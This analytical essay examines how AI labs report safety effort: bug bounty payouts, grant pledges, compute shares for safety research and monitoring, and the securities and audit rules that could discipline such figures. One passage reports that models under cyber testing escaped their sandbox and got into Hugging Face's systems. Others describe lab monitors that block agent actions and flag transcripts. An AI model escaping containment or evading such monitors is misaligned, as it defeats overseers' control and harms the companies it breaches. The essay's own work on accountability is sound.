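In 2024 Google paid $55,000 for AI flaws and received about 150 reports, according to MediaPost's *Google Paid $11.8M In Bug Bounties In 2024*. The amount paid in 2025 was 16 times as large. Much of the increase probably came from the Tokyo event and the new program, so it does not show that Google's AI products had 16 times as many flaws or that researchers did 16 times as much work.

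The maximum reward for Google's AI program is also advertised as two different amounts. The $30,000 in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* includes the multiplier for good reports; without it, the top reward is $20,000. The program covers rogue actions by AI systems, theft of sensitive data or of a model, and help with phishing. Like OpenAI's safety program, it does not pay for jailbreaks that only make a model produce forbidden content.

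| Program | Largest advertised reward | Published payments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | $172,000 with bonuses (November 2026) | 417 findings by March 2026; recent average $590.95 |
| OpenAI, safety | $7,500 | Six findings by mid-2026; recent average $250 |
| OpenAI, biology | $50,000 (July 2026) | None in the announcement |
| Anthropic, 2024 prototype | $15,000 | No universal jailbreak; no total given |
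| Anthropic, February 2025 demonstration | $20,000 | $55,000 to four participants |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | $25,000 | None in the announcement |
| Google, AI | $30,000 with multiplier | $350,000 to $390,000 in 2025, or $890,000 for all AI flaws |

### What a low payout can mean

A company that has paid very little in bounties can fairly reply that its system is hard to break. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* gives this as the most likely explanation for OpenAI's six payments, but also suggests that too few people may know about the program, or that OpenAI may define valid findings narrowly to save money. As the post notes, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish what it rejected or why.

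Low payouts can also discourage researchers from submitting the reports that would earn larger ones. In the invented case, the average report earned $50. If a report takes ten hours to prepare, that is $5 an hour, and skilled researchers will find better-paid work. The company then receives few good reports and pays little, whether or not its system is robust.

The number of reports doesn't show how much work went into them either, especially now that AI can write them. Two hundred reports may represent months of expert work or an afternoon of automated guessing. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) describes AI-generated reports as a growing problem across the industry and notes that the Internet Bug Bounty, another program, had paused submissions.

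A breakdown of the rejected reports would be more useful. Suppose staff could not reproduce 190 of the 195 reports the invented company rejected. If experienced testers had also spent thousands of hours on the system, the low payout of $10,000 would be good evidence of robustness. But if 120 of the 195 reports described real jailbreaks that the rules excluded, the payout would mostly reflect the rules.

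Anthropic's 2024 result is more informative than OpenAI's six payments because Anthropic published the number of active participants, an estimate of their hours and the test they had to pass. Readers therefore know that many people tried hard and failed. The participants' skill is harder to judge, but a company could check it by planting a known flaw and counting how many of them find it.

Duplicate reports also help estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose two groups test the same system independently. The first finds ten flaws and the second finds eight, four of which the first group also found. Since the first group found half of the second group's flaws, it probably found about half of all the flaws, which would put the total near 20 and leave six undiscovered. If seven of the eight had been duplicates, the estimate would be about 11, and the two groups would have found nearly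 all of them. The estimate is too low when both groups look in the same easy places, but it requires only a count of duplicates, which companies already keep to avoid paying twice.

### Announced, committed and disbursed

Grants raise a different problem, because months or years can pass between an announcement and a payment. A funder announces money when it states publicly what it intends to give. It commits money when it promises a specific amount to a named recipient, and disburses money when it pays the recipient. Companies often use "commit" for all three.

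In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment grants for outside research on controlling very capable AI. This pledge was much clearer than its July 2023 compute pledge because it specified a dollar amount and a narrow purpose. The $10 million was the amount announced, and only a list of awards and payments could show how much of it reached researchers.

In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (February 2026), OpenAI promised $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, an international fund created by UK AISI. The money was entirely for alignment research and was meant for projects in the funding round then under way. OpenAI valued the grant at about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the fund's total of over £27 million. That total includes the grant, so adding the two figures would count OpenAI's contribution twice.

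The UK government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, refers to about 60 projects. If they use the whole fund, they receive an average of about £450,000 each, and OpenAI's share pays for about 12 of them. But Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that the pool already supported 60 projects and that a second round would follow that year. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar program in 2026 was unlikely. None of these sources shows how much of OpenAI's $7.5 million had reached researchers.

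A grant stated in dollars can cost the giver less than the stated amount. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* describes small cybersecurity grants paid as credits for using OpenAI's own models. A $10,000 credit costs the company less than $10,000 if it charges more for its models than they cost to run, and nothing if the researcher never uses the credit. In the same post, OpenAI reported that it had funded 28 cybersecurity projects but did not give a sum.

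### The OpenAI Foundation's billions

The largest sums come from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it announced $25 billion for curing diseases and "AI resilience", its name for preparing society for the effects of AI. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that the Foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programs.

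Others described the $1 billion promise as firmer or narrower than it was. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, wrote that the Foundation had pledged to grant the money. "Pledged" is stronger than "expects", and a grant does not return money to the funder, as an investment may. The headline also presents the whole sum as a response to job losses, although jobs are only one of the four areas.

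The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* calls the $1 billion an early part of the $25 billion. OpenAI wrote only that the $1 billion "includes early investments" toward the $25 billion, and two of the four areas, jobs and community programs, do not obviously belong to that larger commitment. "This year" is also slightly inaccurate, since twelve months from the announcement end in March 2027. The Foundation could still reach $1 billion by then even if it had spent very little by December 2026.

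Neither total shows how much is for AI safety. AI resilience is the closest category, but it shares the $25 billion with medical research, so a company that cites the full amount as safety funding would be counting money for curing diseases. If AI resilience received a tenth of the $1 billion, only some of that $100 million might go to making AI systems themselves safer.

The value of a pledge depends on when the money is paid as well as what it is for. The March 2026 statement that links the two pledges sets no end date for the $25 billion. At $1 billion a year, paying it would take 25 years, and the payments would be worth about $14 billion today at a 5 percent discount rate. Money that arrives in 2050 would also be of little use to a safety researcher in 2027.

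According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the Foundation launched this smaller, $50 million fund for community groups in September 2025, awarded $40.5 million to 208 organizations that December and awarded the remaining $9.5 million later. Adding the three announced figures gives $100 million, twice the actual amount. The Foundation has since promised another $50 million for 2026, which counts toward the $1 billion. The first recipients work in areas such as job training, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy, so this isn't funding for safety research either.

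The Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's share price. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) put the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at roughly $130 billion. The Next Web gives about the same figure for the whole company, which would make the stake much smaller. On Bloomberg Government's figure, the $25 billion pledge is 19 percent of the stake, and it would be 38 percent if the shares lost half their value. Because the pledge is in dollars, the amount promised would stay the same, but the Foundation would have to give up twice as many shares to pay for it.

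## The compute shares that labs published in August and September 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a percentage related to how much computing power their own safety researchers get, which is hard to infer from a company's bounties and grants. OpenAI announced that a new monitoring system added about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covered. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development (R&D) compute during one week in July.

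Both figures describe compute in use, so they are more informative than a promise about the future. But their denominators differ, and neither is the company's total compute.

### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic published the 6 percent figure on September 17, along with measurements of how much of its research AI does and how well the company oversees its AI agents (systems that work through tasks on their own). A few days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley (2026) notes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company also explained its methods so that other labs could measure the same things.

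Anthropic's 6 percent estimate covers compute it used from July 13 to 20. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company's count of safety research left out work that also made models more capable, as well as a separate pool of compute that runs its safety classifiers. Anthropic therefore called the estimate conservative.

The rule for counting mixed work can greatly change the reported safety share. Suppose a company uses 100 units of R&D compute, with 6 for pure safety research, 79 for making models more capable and 15 for work that does both. Under Anthropic's rule, the safety share is 6 percent. A company that counted the mixed work as safety would report 21 percent, and one that excluded it from both the numerator and the denominator would report 7.1 percent.

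To its credit, Anthropic chose the rule that gives the lowest figure. But someone still has to decide which work is mixed. For example, research on getting a model to follow instructions can make the model both safer and easier to sell. If staff reclassified three of the 15 mixed units as pure safety research, the share would rise from 6 to 9 percent without any change in the work.

One week is also a short period for measuring compute, because large training runs start and stop. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute every week, while all other R&D uses 94 during a large training run and 54 between runs. Safety's share is then 6 percent during a run and 10 percent between runs. An average over a year would be harder to distort, whether by accident or by choosing a convenient week.

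Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so the share does not measure its whole safety effort. This is reasonable, since a team that mostly reads transcripts may need few chips. But a compute share can reveal a problem that a headcount would miss, such as the Superalignment team's reported shortage of chips.

### Two readings of 12 percent

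Anthropic published a second percentage for the same week, about 12 percent, and news reports disagree about what it measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven research, while IT之家's report describes it as the share of compute for AI-driven research that went to safety.

Suppose Anthropic used 1,000 units of R&D compute, which means safety research got 60. On EconoTimes' reading, AI-driven research used 120 units, and nobody can tell how many of those went to safety. On IT之家's reading, AI-driven research may have used up to 500 units, because 12 percent of any larger amount would exceed the 60 units that all safety research received.

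EconoTimes' reading seems more likely. The same article reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a company would need to measure that share to limit it. But IT之家's account of the compute figures is more detailed, so this is not certain.

If EconoTimes is right, the 6 percent for safety and the 12 percent for AI-driven work can overlap, because an AI agent that runs a safety experiment belongs in both categories. Adding the two figures would count that agent's compute twice. Together the categories cover between 12 and 18 percent of R&D compute, and safety could make up anything from none to half of the AI-driven part. That share matters to anyone who worries that AI agents will speed up capabilities research much more than safety research.

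On either reading, the 12 percent is a share of compute, so it measures something different from Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August. For that estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI was in charge. AI can lead 26 percent of the work while using 12 percent of the compute if it leads many small programming jobs while people direct the largest training runs.

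### From R&D compute to all compute

Anthropic's 6 percent leaves out the compute that serves customers. Converting it into a share of everything takes one more number:

share of all compute = share of R&D compute × R&D's share of all compute

| R&D's share of all compute | What 6 percent of R&D compute becomes |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 3.0% |
| 68% | 4.1% |
| 80% | 4.8% |

The second row uses the proportion that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's spending in 2025. The third comes from an example by Dean and Larsen, whose imaginary company gives 64 percent of its compute to capabilities R&D and 4 percent to other R&D, including safety research. That 4 percent of all compute is 5.9 percent of R&D compute, which happens to be almost exactly Anthropic's figure. The company also uses another 4 percent of its compute for safeguard classifiers, so it could announce that safety gets 4, 6 or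 8 percent, depending on whether it divides by all compute or by R&D compute and whether it includes the classifiers.

Safety's share of R&D compute can also rise when safety research gets no additional compute. If the imaginary company moved half of its R&D compute to serving customers but kept safety compute the same, safety's share of R&D compute would double to 11.8 percent, while its share of all compute would stay at 4 percent. This could happen in practice, since Anthropic expects its own figures to shift if developers coordinate on slowing down. Readers would then need both shares to tell whether safety research had grown or other research had shrunk.

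### OpenAI's 20 percent overhead

OpenAI announced its monitoring system on August 18, after two worrying events. In July, models that it was testing for hacking skills had escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On August 7, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk. The company paused some training for two weeks. Constantin reports that the new system monitors the riskiest work and adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of that work.

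The monitored work is the denominator here. If it made up a tenth of OpenAI's compute, it would account for 10 units out of every 100. Monitoring would add 2 units, bringing the total to 102, so its share of the new total would be just under 2 percent. In general, where c is the monitored fraction of the original compute:

monitoring's share of the new total = 0.2c ÷ (1 + 0.2c)

| Share of the original compute that OpenAI monitors | Monitoring's share of the new total |
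|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

Even if OpenAI monitored everything it ran, monitoring would take up only a sixth of its compute.

The calculation assumes that OpenAI adds chips to run the monitoring. If the monitored work and its monitor have to share the original 10 units, the work gets 8.3 and the monitor gets 1.7. Monitoring then uses slightly less compute than it would with added chips, but the monitored projects lose a sixth of theirs. Researchers would notice that loss much more than a 2 percent increase in the company's total compute.

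"Compute cost" may mean chip time or money. If the monitor runs on older chips that cost half as much per hour, spending 20 percent more money buys 40 percent more chip-hours. OpenAI also said it would not bill customers for the overhead. This could mean that the monitoring covers some of OpenAI's work for customers, which would make the monitored share larger, or only that OpenAI won't raise prices to pay for monitoring its own research.

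Overhead is a poor measure of protection because a better monitor may need less compute. If OpenAI found a way to catch the same problems with half the compute, its overhead would fall to 10 percent and it would appear to be doing less.

Anthropic reported its monitoring in counts of decisions and transcripts, not as a share of compute. In August its real-time system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in all. A second system, which reviews what agents have already done, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people examine the 50 or so with the highest priority, according to IT之家. These figures can't be converted into an overhead. They are also hard to interpret on their own, because a low rate of blocked actions may mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor blocks too little.

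### Comparison with the 2023 pledge

| | OpenAI, July 2023 | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 20% | About 20% | About 6% |
| Numerator | Work on superintelligence alignment | Extra compute for monitoring | Safety research, without mixed work or classifiers |
| Denominator | All compute secured by July 2023 | Compute cost of the monitored work | Compute used for AI R&D |
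| Period | Four years | While the system runs | July 13 to 20, 2026 |
| Basis | Promised | Added to work under way | Used |

OpenAI's two 20 percent figures measure different things, but the monitoring could still count toward the 2023 pledge, which was about research on superintelligence but which OpenAI now applies to safety work throughout the company. At OpenAI's estimated computing capacity at the end of 2025, monitoring a tenth of its work would take the equivalent of about 35,000 H100 chips. Running them for nine and a half months would supply 27,500 H100-equivalent years, the most that the smallest reading of the pledge could require. On that reading, the monitoring, which OpenAI introduced as a security measure after a break-in, could fulfil the pledge before its July 2027 deadline.

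Anthropic's 6 percent may represent a larger share of a company's present compute than OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent. If R&D takes half of Anthropic's compute, the company gives about 3 percent of its current total to safety research. A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute was at most 1.6 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

### Publications as a substitute

Companies rarely publish compute shares, so outsiders have looked for other signs of how much of a lab's research is about safety. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, counted 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used Google's Gemini to estimate from each title the probability that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probabilities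 to one or zero and fitted a trend for each company.

Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. The decline at Anthropic surprised Finke, who suggested that the company might be doing as much safety research as before but publishing more about its products.

The rounding alone can distort the count. If ten posts each have a 40 percent chance of being about safety, they count as zero safety posts, although about four probably are about safety.

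Readers of the forum version of Finke's analysis found more serious problems. One noted that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website for alignment research, which Finke had not searched. If 30 of the 86 posts were about safety, the share would be 35 percent, and adding another 30 from the alignment site would raise it to 52 percent. Anthropic could also have produced the downward trend by moving its safety posts to the other site over the years. Finke accepted the criticism and planned a second version.

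Another reader objected that Google DeepMind does far more scientific research outside its main language models than the other two labs. Companies keep most of their work on improving leading models secret, but can publish science freely. The science papers therefore add to Google DeepMind's total and lower its safety share. Suppose 40 of its 233 papers are about safety, or 17 percent, and 100 of the others are about science unrelated to language models. Leaving out those 100 raises the share to 30 percent.

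The science papers belong in the total if the question is how a company divides all its research, but not if it is how the company divides its work on leading AI models. For the second question, the total is missing unpublished work. If Google DeepMind also had 400 secret results on making its models more capable, safety's share would fall from 30 to 7.5 percent. Secrecy therefore makes every lab's safety share look too high, while including the science papers makes Google DeepMind's look too low. The reader who raised the objection concluded that public data can't answer the question at all.

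That is probably right for comparisons between companies. A count might still reveal a change within one company if its publishing habits stayed the same, but they often don't. Finke acknowledged that the main fault of the analysis was treating a blog post and a paper as equal units, and suggested weighting publications by their number of authors. The count would then better reflect people's time, but not compute. A lab could devote a third of its publications and 6 percent of its R&D compute to safety.

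### What outsiders could verify

Nobody outside the companies can check the 6 percent or 20 percent figure from public information. Epoch AI's estimates of a company's chip fleet do not show what the chips were computing. An evaluator would need the company's usage logs and the rule that staff used to label each job. The logs should be good evidence, and Wheatley reports that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". The labels are harder to check because they depend on judgement.

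Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organizations in the company. They would have access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and would monitor figures such as the compute share, verify safety practices and report incidents.

In 2026, the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, used unusually deep access to Anthropic to study how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the work of about two and a half full-time people from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The data included training compute in each domain, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*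 (2026). An evaluator would need similar records to check the 6 percent safety share, but METR was studying the pace of progress, and its conclusions do not confirm that figure.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state whether they depended on redacted material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

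Readers of the assessment therefore know METR's conclusion and roughly what was redacted, but they have to trust METR for much of the reasoning. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the report, and supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest. The redactions are worth accepting if the alternative is no outside access, but they would not be if companies began to cite such reports as proof that the public can check their numbers.

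One of METR's findings concerns a public statement that was less precise than the private estimate behind it. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but it would have fit a factor of 1.3 equally well, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

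The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR had access to internal data but was still uncertain about what to measure. Using Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. An evaluator who checked the 6 percent figure would face the same difficulty with mixed work, and would have to publish the definition used along with the result.

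Outside reviewers can also catch counting errors. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. In a survey of 20 people, a single answer changes the result by five percentage points. METR had also criticized the sample size and judged that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion, though METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds.

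Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence applies less strongly to a compute share. An evaluator could confirm that safety research used 6 percent of R&D compute under a published definition without revealing how many chips the company has or how it trains its models. A finer breakdown, such as the split between training stages, would be more useful to competitors and so harder to publish.

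## What accounting and auditing require of a reported number

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which brought the figures in its filing under US securities law. Regulators have long experience with numbers that companies define for themselves, so a developer has less freedom to define a compute share in a securities filing than in a blog post, where it can choose any definition and change it later without telling anyone.

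Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contains a preliminary prospectus, the document investors read before deciding whether to buy shares. On its cover, Anthropic warns that the information "is not complete and may be changed" and that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, therefore doesn't vouch for the figures. Companies take care over them largely because, once a registration statement takes effect, people who bought the shares can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in it, and an honest mistake is no defense for the company.

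### The metrics in Anthropic's filing

According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic defines Run-Rate Revenue as 28 days of usage revenue times 13, plus a month of subscription revenue times 12. If customers paid $5 billion for usage over 28 days and $0.8 billion for a month of subscriptions, the metric would be $74.6 billion. In May, the same formula had circulated in a Reuters Breakingviews passage, quoted by Willison (2026), that attributed it to an unnamed source. Anthropic left the metric's value blank in October, and it was still blank in the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic therefore committed to a formula in the filing before it filled in the number.

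Another metric, "compute efficiency", is revenue divided by the cost of compute and infrastructure. The research firm Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, gives it as 2.08 for the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 for the third, when revenue was $16.956 billion and the cost was $9.863 billion. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) gives two values for late 2025, 67 cents of sales per dollar of cost and 0.69. A reader with both underlying amounts can resolve such a discrepancy by division.

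The ratio also depends on how Anthropic records revenue. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Anthropic reports gross revenue from sales through cloud marketplaces and books the marketplaces' fees as an expense. Suppose a customer pays $100, the marketplace keeps $20 and the compute costs $40. Compute efficiency is 2.5 on gross revenue and 2.0 on the $80 that Anthropic receives, although the profit is the same.

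None of the metrics these accounts take from the filing measures safety work. The closest is an estimate, reported by Sacra, that customers who broke Anthropic's usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That figure combines possible misuse with contract violations that may be harmless, and because it is a share of revenue, it doesn't measure how dangerous any misuse was.

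Rijo reports that in the November amendment, Anthropic also warned that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The policy sets that threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. US courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as a possibility when it has already happened. Whether "may imminently" is accurate depends on how Anthropic measures a doubling, so an ambiguous unit in a safety policy now carries some legal risk.

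A prospectus also changes a company's incentives. A lab may want its safety effort to look large to the public, but investors may see that effort as a cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic used the filing to play down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. If so, reporting a safety share in securities filings could replace a bias toward high figures with a bias toward low ones.

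The filing is more useful as a guide to what "secured" compute might mean, because securities rules require a company to separate what it has spent from what it has promised to spend, and the two amounts are very different.

| Basis | Anthropic's figure | A fifth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments and leases signed, running as far as 2045 | $895.4 billion | $179 billion |
| The part due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026 | $69.8 billion | $14 billion |
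| Compute and infrastructure expense, January to September 2026 | $18.8 billion | $3.8 billion |

A company in this position that promised "20 percent of the compute we've secured" could mean any of these, and the largest is 48 times the smallest. Even the total depends on which commitments are counted. Tully counts $630 billion in seven contracts from the October filing, and Anthropic can't cancel about 70 percent of that amount. The $895.4 billion in the amendment also includes short-term commitments and leases that have not yet started.

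### Rules for numbers a company defines itself

In January 2020, the SEC issued guidance on operating metrics. It applies to almost any number a company might use in the part of a filing where management discusses the company's results. The SEC's examples include monthly active users and sales per square foot, as well as total energy consumed and the number of data breaches. The share of compute used for safety would fit easily on that list.

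The SEC generally expects a company that reports such a metric to define it clearly, explain how it is calculated, say why it is useful to investors and describe how management uses it. The company should also consider whether the number would be misleading unless it disclosed the underlying estimates and assumptions. If the company changes its method, it should consider disclosing what changed, why, and the effect on current and earlier figures. If the change is significant enough, the company may have to recalculate the earlier figures.

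The word "consider" leaves companies much discretion, and the SEC doesn't require them to publish any particular metric. But a company that followed the guidance would almost certainly have had to define "secured" if it published OpenAI's 2023 pledge as a metric.

The SEC applies stricter rules to non-GAAP measures. Such a measure starts from a figure calculated under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the US rules for financial statements, and adds or leaves out something. A company that uses one in a filing must show the closest GAAP figure at least as prominently, provide a reconciliation that lists the adjustments between the two, and explain why the adjusted figure is useful. The SEC's staff have also warned that a company may mislead investors if it removes a type of charge this year but left similar charges in last year, or if it removes one-off losses but keeps one-off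 gains.

Adjustments can turn an operating loss into a positive margin. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports an adjusted operating margin of 10 percent for the first half of 2026, when Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million. According to Sacra, the adjusted figures exclude pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions. In the third quarter, the excluded contributions included about $2 billion for a program that matches employees' donations.

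| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss under GAAP | −$0.57 billion | −3% |
| After adding back about $2 billion for donation matching | $1.4 billion | 8% |
| After adding back the other excluded costs, about $1.1 billion | $2.5 billion | 15% |

The last row is calculated backward from the 15 percent that Sacra reports. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg before the amendment came out, gives 11 percent for the same quarter, a difference of roughly $700 million. A reconciliation would show whether Bloomberg had early numbers or a different list of exclusions, which readers can't tell from the two percentages.

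Dina (2026), in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*, describes a more extreme case, an 80 percent margin that leaves out the cost of training models. In the second quarter, spending on compute and infrastructure of all kinds was 48 percent of revenue, so a margin that counted all of it could not have exceeded 52 percent.

Many companies outside the United States follow International Financial Reporting Standards. One of these, IFRS 18, applies to financial years beginning on or after January 1, 2027. It covers "management-defined performance measures," which are subtotals of income and expenses, such as adjusted profit, that a company uses in public statements to convey management's view of its performance. The company must disclose these measures in a single note to its financial statements, so auditors will check them too. IFRS 18 would not apply to Anthropic's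 6 percent figure, because Anthropic reports under GAAP and a share of chip-hours isn't a subtotal of income and expenses.

| | SEC guidance on metrics | SEC non-GAAP rules | IFRS 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Clear definition and method of calculation | Every adjustment listed | Method of calculation, and what aspect of performance it shows |
| Reconciliation | No general requirement | To the closest GAAP figure | To the closest standard subtotal, with the tax effect of each item |
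| Change of method | Consider disclosing the difference, reason and effect, and recalculating earlier figures | Unexplained inconsistency may be misleading | Explain the change and its effects, give reasons, and restate earlier figures unless impracticable |
| Audit | Usually none | Usually none, since companies must keep these measures out of the audited statements | Yes, as part of the notes |

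IFRS 18 also requires a company that stops using a measure to say so and give its reasons. Anthropic did less than that when it dropped the fourfold testing trigger from its safety policy. Without this requirement, a company could drop an adjusted profit figure without saying so in the year the figure turned bad.

### Restating earlier figures

Suppose a lab reports that safety research took 6 percent of its R&D compute. The next year, the lab starts counting the monitoring of its AI agents as safety work. Monitoring takes 3 percent of R&D compute in both years and was already included in the R&D total.

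| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 6 units | 6 units |
| Monitoring | 3 units | 3 units |
| All other R&D | 91 units | 91 units |
| Headlines without restatement | 6% | 9% |
| Headlines with restatement | 9% | 9% |

Without restatement, safety appears to have grown by half. Recalculating the first year under the new definition also gives 9 percent, so the apparent growth disappears. The new definition may well be better than the old one, but switching to it can't be evidence of extra effort.

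Restatement doesn't always remove the whole increase. If monitoring had taken only 1 unit in the first year and other R&D 93, the restated safety share would rise from 7 to 9 percent. That is a real increase of 2 points, while an unrestated series would show 3. The total may also need adjusting. If monitoring had previously been counted outside R&D compute, the lab would have to add it to both safety compute and total R&D compute, and its new share would be 9 out of 103, or 8.7 percent.

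A company may lack the records to restate its first-year figure, for example because it didn't log monitoring separately that year. It can still publish the second year's figure under both definitions, as 6 and 9 percent, so that readers can compare the 6 percent with the first year and the 9 percent with later years.

American accountants tend to reserve "restatement" for correcting errors and use "recast" when a company recalculates old figures under a new method. The distinction is useful because an error means the first figure was wrong when the company published it. Both GAAP and the international standards treat a new estimate differently from a new method. If a company finds that its machines will last five years instead of four, it changes its figures from then on and does not revise earlier ones.

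This gives companies a way to avoid restating. A lab that wanted to keep its apparent jump from 6 to 9 percent could describe the change as a better estimate of how much of its work is for safety. When the two kinds of change are hard to tell apart, the international standards treat the change as a new estimate, which would help the lab. No one could show that monitoring had crossed the boundary unless the boundary had been written down beforehand.

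### What an auditor needs before starting

Assurance is an independent practitioner's conclusion about whether a reported figure meets stated criteria. ISAE 3000 is the main international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial statements. Under it, a practitioner must decide before accepting the work that the criteria are suitable, meaning that they have five characteristics. The criteria for a safety share could lack any of the five.

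| Characteristic | What it means | A rule that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps its intended users make decisions | Counting chips reserved for safety when readers want to know what the team used |
| Completeness | The criteria omit nothing that could change those decisions | No rule for models that a lab runs internally to do research |
| Reliability | Different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results | "Work that contributes to safety" |
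| Neutrality | The criteria don't favor one result | Counting mixed work as safety, but leaving it out of the total |
| Understandability | Users can tell what the figure means | "Safety-weighted effective compute", without an explanation |

The users must also have access to the criteria. An auditor can't usefully confirm "ten percent for safety" to the public if the definition is in a confidential spreadsheet.

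Reliability is probably the hardest test for safety work to pass, and a simple check can make it look easier than it is. Suppose two reviewers sort the same 200 equally large computing jobs, and each labels 12 of them as safety. Both report 6 percent, but only six jobs are on both lists. The reviewers agree on 188 of the 200 jobs, or 94 percent, because most jobs obviously have nothing to do with safety. They agree on only a third of the 18 jobs that at least one of them labeled as safety. A company could still quote the matching totals or the 94 percent as proof that its rule works.

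ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion that the figure is correct in all material respects. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest the figure was materially wrong. Readers can easily miss the difference in a press release, which can describe either as "independently assured".

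For a compute share, limited assurance might involve interviewing the staff who label jobs and comparing the logged hours with the cloud bill. Reasonable assurance would normally mean testing the logging system and tracing a larger sample of jobs back to what they ran. The standard sets no sample size, but a larger sample can rule out smaller error rates. An auditor who checks 60 random jobs and finds no wrong labels can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 5 percent of all jobs are mislabeled. If jobs are of equal size, a true share of little more than 1 percent could still be reported as 6 percent. If the auditor checks 300 random jobs and finds no wrong labels, the limit falls to about 1 percent, so the true share behind a reported 6 percent is probably at least 5 percent.

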